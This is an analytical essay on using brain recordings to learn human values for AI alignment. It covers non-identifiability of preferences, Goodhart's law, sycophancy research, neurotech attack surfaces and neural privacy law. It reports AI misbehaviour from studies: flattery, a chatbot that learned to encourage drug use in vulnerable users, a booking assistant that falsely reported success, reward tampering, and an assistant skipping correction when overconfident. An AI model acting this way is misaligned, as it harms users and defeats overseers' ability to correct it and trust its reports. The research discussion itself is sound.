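If someone loses a chess game to their niece, they may be a bad player or they may want her to win. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this ambiguity is general. Call everything a person would do in every situation their policy, π. An explanation of π combines a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, with a planner p, which turns wants into actions, competently or not. It fits the behavior if p(R) = π. At least three absurd explanations always fit:

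- The person is perfectly rational, and R gives one point for doing exactly what they do and zero for anything else.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational. R is the negative of the function above, and p always picks the worst option.
- The person wants nothing. R is zero everywhere, and p produces π regardless.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule these out. Each one takes only a few extra lines of code once π is written down. The realistic explanation, with all of a person's goals and biases, also has to generate π, so it can't be much simpler than these.

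The proof still applies to brain recordings alone, because the same three constructions fit even if π covers the person's brain activity as well as their actions. Recordings help only when combined with an assumption about what some of the activity means. Bucher, Yan and colleagues, in *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, are developing a theory of this kind. They assume that activity in the ventral striatum encodes reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. On that assumption, a jump in activity in the chess player's ventral striatum when the niece wins would suggest that the player wanted her to win.

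That would be real progress, because it would rule out explanations that behavior alone can't. But the assumption comes from neuroscience, and it identifies what a learning system in the brain treats as reward. A gambler who is trying to quit will probably still show a strong brain response to a win. Even with a better scan, someone has to decide whether that response or the wish to stop reflects the gambler's values.

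A commenter raised a similar concern in a forum discussion about neurotechnology and alignment. Around 2010, the commenter had predicted that researchers would have a draft of human values, based on neuroscience, before AI systems approached human-level generality. The commenter now thinks researchers did not pursue this approach, and argued that it needs theories of how the brain makes decisions as well as better tools and more data. Donoso's reason for not waiting for such theories is that later discoveries could make old recordings more informative. This applies only to recordings detailed enough to contain the relevant activity, and nobody yet knows which those are.

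### Whether values have a clean mechanism in the brain

Garrett Baker is more hopeful. In *Neuroscience and Alignment*, he argues that the human brain is a working example of a system with human values, so researchers can study it scientifically without first settling much philosophy. He hopes values, or whatever generates them, have clean mechanisms in the brain that researchers could understand separately from everything else.

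He also argues that the research is worthwhile even if this hope fails. If human morality depends on every computation in the brain, then a model trained with RLHF can't be aligned either, because it doesn't simulate an entire brain. Only digital copies of human brains could be aligned. I(V; B) would then be high, but nobody could extract V. This argument seems too strong. A calculator gets the same sums as a person without copying the person's neurons, and a language model could likewise reach the same moral judgments through different computations. Baker would need to show that morality is unlike arithmetic in this respect.

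One commenter thought Baker was conflating two claims. The first is that values are represented so clearly that researchers could find them by inspecting the brain from the bottom up. The second is that values can be separated from everything else in the brain, but only after someone has worked out what to look for. Baker replied that neuroscientists can work from the top down, starting with a theory of what the brain is doing. The commenter answered that this amounts to solving the hard conceptual problem directly, which would perhaps be easier in AI models because researchers can manipulate them more freely.

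Another commenter compared moral reasoning to a puddle that fits its hole. The commenter argued that people's moral reasoning stays in balance with their social surroundings and biological limits, so copying it into a brain 357 times larger might destroy the fit. Baker doubted that a larger brain would lose something as basic as the drive not to kill one's family for no reason. He added that finding which conditions keep values stable is a technical problem. He may be right about the most basic drives, but developers also need an AI system to handle questions on which decent people disagree, and the surroundings probably matter much more on those questions.

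Those disagreements also limit what can be learned from any one person's brain. Even if a decoder could read exactly how strongly each of two neighbors feels about a proposed homeless shelter, the readings wouldn't be on a common scale. The fMRI signal is a percentage change from a person's own baseline, so a 2% response in one neighbor and a 1% response in the other doesn't show that the first cares twice as much. Whoever combines the readings has to decide how to weigh one person's against another's, and whether strength of feeling should count at all.

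### Whether AI systems already know enough

A more basic objection is that AI systems may not lack information about human values. One commenter on the effective altruism forum argued that the difficulty in alignment is making an AI system's thinking "aimable at all", not helping it understand what people want. On this view, better data could specify human values more accurately, but developers still couldn't reliably make an AI system pursue them.

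The experiment by Karpov and colleagues provides some support for the first half of this. Their best DeBERTa model, trained only on text with human labels, agreed with people on 92% of the standard benchmark questions. On a harder set of questions, the best score was 79%. Today's leading models are far larger and more capable, so they are probably not held back by ignorance of ordinary moral opinion. Brain data might still help with questions that text covers badly, such as what a particular person would want or how bad an unfamiliar experience would feel.

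Knowing and acting are also less separate in training than the objection implies. To train a model to act on human values, developers need a way to score its behavior, and errors in the scores become errors in the model. They increasingly use AI feedback, in which another model, rather than a person, judges the outputs. The practical question is therefore whether a brain signal would improve on an AI judge that is cheap, fast and already well informed.

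A commenter on the January 2023 workshop proposed testing this. The commenter suggested that a crude signal of disgust or fear might be more trustworthy than AI feedback, especially when it comes from many people. Simple EEG or even a smartwatch that measures skin conductance might be enough, so researchers could run the comparison with existing equipment.

Zhang and colleagues came close to doing so in 2026. When the EEG indicated dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the image prompt. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92% after revision. But the researchers compared the result only with the first attempt, so the improvement may come more from the extra attempts than from the brain signal. They could have tested this by having an AI judge decide when to revise, using any of the automatic measures with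 which they had scored how well the images matched the prompt.

A fair test would have an AI judge, a brain decoder and ordinary raters evaluate the same outputs, then compare their ratings with what people conclude after time to reflect. Brain data could be useful even if it didn't perform best. An AI judge may share blind spots with the model it is judging because both learned from similar text, and a brain signal would presumably have different ones.

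Suppose that good and bad outputs are equally common, that the AI judge is right 90% of the time, and that its errors are independent of the decoder's. If the judge approves an output but one person's brain signal, decoded with 70% accuracy, indicates disapproval, the odds that the output is good fall from 9:1 to about 4:1, which isn't enough to overrule the judge. If the signals indicate disapproval from a majority of nine people, the odds fall to about even, and it would be worth asking someone to look carefully at the output.

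## What happens when an AI system optimizes for a brain signal

Using a brain signal to check an AI system's finished outputs is fairly safe, because nobody has trained the system to get a good reading. Training the system on the signal is riskier, because it makes the system more likely to do whatever raises the reading, even when that gives people nothing they value.

### Goodhart's law and wireheading

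Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes for the measure. A call center that pays staff per call will get shorter calls, but not necessarily more solved problems. Wireheading is a more extreme failure, in which someone produces the rewarded state directly. In *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic uses the term to mean manipulating the brain's pleasure or motivation systems, usually harmfully, and gives substance abuse as an example. AI researchers also use it for a system that tampers with its own reward, such as by altering a decoder so that its output always indicates satisfaction.

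Cvitkovic suggests making measured wellbeing part of an AI system's objective. He warns that developers would need to avoid both problems carefully, but doesn't say how.

A simple model shows how the first problem arises. Suppose that the signal is S = V + E, where V is an output's value to the person and E is error. Both are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and the same variance. E includes noise from the decoder and any gap between the person's reaction and their considered view, so even a perfect decoder would not remove it. Then

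average V at a given S = S × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

so an output that scores 4 has an expected value of only 2.

With this effect alone, choosing from more outputs still gives people better ones on average, although the score overstates their value. If both variances are 1, the best-scoring of 10 outputs has an average score of about 2.2 and an average value of about 1.1. For the best-scoring of 1,000, those averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3.

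The situation is worse if the system can raise E. If flattery adds 2 points to E and nothing to V, a flattering output that scores 4 is worth only 1 on average. Suppose each extra dose of flattery adds 1 point to E but takes 0.25 from V because it replaces useful content. Each dose then raises the score by 0.75 while the person gets less value, and training will favor more flattery as long as this pattern holds.

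One of the 2025 robot-arm experiments may be a mild example of this, since the arm became too cautious when the researchers gave the brain signal more weight.

Developers can limit the damage by optimizing less for the brain signal. In the maze experiment, Xu and colleagues phased out the brain signal during training, which worked because the game's own reward could replace it. An AI system learning human values from brain data would have no second reward to use instead, because developers would be using brain data for lack of a good alternative.

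Cvitkovic argues that neurotechnology could eventually raise wellbeing beyond what any other method can achieve, and that nobody knows how good experience can get. An extremely high reading might therefore come from a successful treatment or from wireheading that resembles a drug addiction, and the reading wouldn't show which. Someone would have to decide which ways of raising it are acceptable, and that value judgment can't be derived from the signal.

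### Evidence from ordinary feedback

Training language models on people's reactions can cause problems, the best studied of which is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users who need correcting. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

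The model had looked good in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began a full rollback three days after the rollout finished. This is a reason for caution about Cvitkovic's suggestion that wellbeing could be one component of an objective, because one flawed component can do harm even when the others are sound.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training has this effect. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false claim scores d points more than every answer that corrects it. Their analysis then gives

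odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βd)

where β is how strongly training pushes the model toward high scores. If d and β are both 1, a model that used to agree 20% of the time will agree about 40% of the time. If β is 2, it will agree about 65% of the time. The source of the score makes no difference to the formula, so a decoder that gave flattery a higher reading would have the same effect.

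Shapira and colleagues also used real reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Optimizing for a signal can therefore also reduce sycophancy, if the signal gives honest answers higher scores often enough.

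Other evidence suggests that human feedback is only part of the cause. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people in three large preference datasets chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models defer to a claim in the prompt even before developers train them on feedback. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects mostly appears later, during the training that turns a model into an assistant.

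The main proposed safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but did not test it. Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that a coarser penalty works when a system picks the best of several answers. The penalty depends on the text of an answer, so developers could also use it with a brain signal. However, they would need a reliable detector of agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

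Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users and found worse behavior than flattery. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognize them and behaved normally with almost everyone else. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

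The researchers tested two safeguards. Mixing in safety training hardly reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Real users may reward such behavior less often than the simulated ones did, but a brain signal that worked for 98% of people could still be dangerous for the other 2%.

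### Whether involuntary reactions are harder to exploit

Brain signals would avoid some weaknesses of ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up out of politeness, but they can't easily fake an error-related potential, and they would probably still produce one if they noticed a mistake and let it pass. However, the signal only helps if they notice the mistake. The users of the booking assistant couldn't see that the booking had failed, so an EEG cap would presumably have shown no error response either.

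An AI system trained on a brain signal is probably more likely to be rewarded for flattery than one trained on ratings. Someone who enjoys a compliment can decide a moment later that it was empty and give the answer a low rating, but a decoder that reads only the first second of pleasure misses that decision. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for wellbeing, argues that affirming answers do well in short-term evaluations even when they encourage risky behavior. That argument may apply to a one-second brain reading, which is a very short-term evaluation. Brain recordings also provide feedback much more often than ratings do, so a system could learn more quickly which phrases please someone.

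The experiments with mazes and robot arms can't show whether training on brain reactions produces more or less flattery than training on ratings, because those tasks offer no opportunity for flattery. A direct test would be to train one chatbot on immediate brain reactions and another on ratings, then compare how often each agrees with false claims.

Two safeguards seem worth including in such a test. Developers could reward an answer only if the person's immediate reaction and their rating a day later are both good. They could also collect reactions from someone other than the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because they may believe the misconceptions in their prompts. A chatbot that learned from its own user's brain would always have this problem.

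An AI system that optimizes for a user's brain signal would also learn a lot about that user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Those profiles were only text, and a record of what pleases or upsets someone could have a larger effect, though nobody has measured it.

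### Devices that alter the brain and devices that only record

Cvitkovic also considers an AI system that deliberately uses neurotechnology against people. He says devices that alter brain activity would give it additional "attack surface". He imagines government officials using a device meant to prevent impulsive behavior. An AI system that took control of it could make the officials more willing to take risks or retaliate, and so escalate a conflict. If the system were rewarded for a brain reading, it could also use a stimulating device to produce that reading directly.

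Some of the technology an AI system would need to influence someone's mood already exists. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's website, notes that adaptive brain stimulators for depression already adjust circuits associated with mood, and that many implants have wireless links and accept software updates. The essay proposes letting the software adjust stimulation only within approved limits, with clinical review of anything outside them. These safeguards would help with malfunctions and crude attacks, but a system might still influence someone's mood while staying within the limits. The essay doesn't report a test of the safeguards against a hostile AI system.

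As a safeguard, Cvitkovic suggests using devices that only record brain activity. He thinks this might remove most of the risk while keeping the devices useful for alignment. This makes sense because the values proposal doesn't require changing anyone's brain activity. But he adds that a malicious AI system could use recordings to tell whether its attempts at persuasion had worked. People can appear to agree with an argument they don't believe, but a system with access to a decoder that detects doubt could try one argument after another until the doubt disappeared.

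Cvitkovic replies that an AI system might have to be so intelligent to manipulate people's values in this way that it wouldn't need neurotechnology to cause existential harm. This is a fair reply for the worst cases, since a system that could secretly steer a government through its officials' headsets would probably have other ways to do so. It is much weaker for everyday manipulation. The model that learned to target vulnerable users had only 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and it learned to do so from thumbs-up ratings alone. Brain recordings could make this kind of manipulation more effective, even for systems far from able to cause a catastrophe.

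A system could also raise its score by changing what a person values. Cvitkovic asks how the law should treat people whose values change by accident, if they would not have wanted the new values beforehand but want to keep them afterward. In the model above, a change in values would affect V rather than E. The person would sincerely approve of the outputs, and even a perfect decoder would not reveal a problem. Developers could compare the person's new judgments with older ones, but they would still have to tell manipulation from an ordinary change of mind.

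In its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the UN agency UNESCO asks countries to ban the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*). It also asks them to restrict the use of neural data for "nudging" and to ban the use of neurotechnology to market to people in their sleep.

Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* quotes Mathews, a skeptic about the urgency of such rules, who knew of no company engaged in this kind of cognitive manipulation and thought it might be two decades away. That is a reasonable view of current products, but Cvitkovic's proposal is for future devices, which he estimates are 10 to 20 years away.

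### When a system no longer needs to ask

More accurate data could cause harm even if nobody misuses it. A commenter on Long's 2021 post warned that adding brain data to current AI designs might make some of them behave worse. The commenter's example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine has a reason to accept correction because it learns about the goal from the person's instructions, but it loses that reason if it can already predict the person accurately.

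Suppose an assistant is considering whether to cancel a user's subscription. There is a 60% chance that the user wants this, in which case canceling is worth 5 points, and a 40% chance that they don't, in which case it is worth −5. Canceling without asking is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point on average. If the assistant asks first, the user can prevent the bad outcome, so the average is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points.

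Now suppose that brain data makes the assistant 99% sure that the user wants to cancel. It estimates that acting alone is worth 4.9 points and asking is worth 4.95. If interrupting the user lowers the value of asking by 0.1 points, the assistant will cancel without asking.

That is fine if the 99% is accurate. But if the decoder has misread another feeling as approval and the true chance is still 60%, the assistant loses an average of 1.9 points by not asking, and the user has no chance to object. Brain data can increase a system's confidence more than its accuracy, especially if the system treats reactions as values.

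The commenter proposed developing methods of learning values that come with principled arguments that more data will lead to better outcomes, but the comment doesn't describe such a method, so there is nothing yet to test. A blunter option is to require the system to obey an instruction to stop, however sure it is of what the user wants. Developers would then have to find a way to make that rule hold in a capable system.

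### Consent and mental privacy

Passive recording makes consent difficult, because people must agree before they know what they will react to. Someone who wears a headset all day to help train an AI system might reveal contempt for their manager or attraction to a friend's spouse. Smart glasses would also film people who never agreed to take part. If the wearer withdraws consent, the company can delete the recordings, but a reward model already trained on them will still reflect what they contained.

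The MIT essay cites the argument that people will start to censor their thinking if they know others can observe it. That self-censorship would also be a problem for alignment, because an AI system would learn from moral reactions that the recording itself had distorted.

Brain data from gaming and wellness devices could also end up in court, a report by the UN Secretary-General warns, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). The report recommends that countries ban the coercive use of neurotechnology in their justice systems and give neural data the highest level of legal protection. These recommendations do not bind governments, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026).

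More than 190 countries adopted the UNESCO Recommendation in November 2025, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026). It is meant to guide national policy, so its effect depends on the laws that countries pass. It covers neural data and other information that could reveal mental states. This could include the heart-rate and skin-conductance readings that Long listed as other sources of data about people.

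Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices. Some states are writing their own rules, and CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes California's efforts to regulate neurotechnology.

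The MIT essay proposes decoding brain signals on the device and sending out only the result, which would give wearers some privacy. This would suit reward training, which needs only a score. But a score of "strong disapproval" attached to a video clip would still reveal what the wearer disapproved of. The approach would also prevent companies from keeping raw recordings, and Donoso wants to collect them now partly so that they can be reanalyzed later.

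People may also be able to block a decoder themselves. The essay describes an fMRI experiment in which participants disrupted language decoding by deliberately thinking of something else. This is one of the few privacy protections researchers have tested, but it takes effort that nobody could keep up through a whole day of passive recording.

The essay also proposes restricting commercial devices to the brain's motor areas, where people form commands to move or speak, unless the patient gives informed consent to broader recording. This conflicts with Cvitkovic's proposal, because a values decoder would almost certainly need other areas and so would depend on that consent. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) argues for rules based on use instead. Under such rules, lawmakers could let a company train a reward model on someone's reactions but forbid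 it to use the same recordings to sell that person things.
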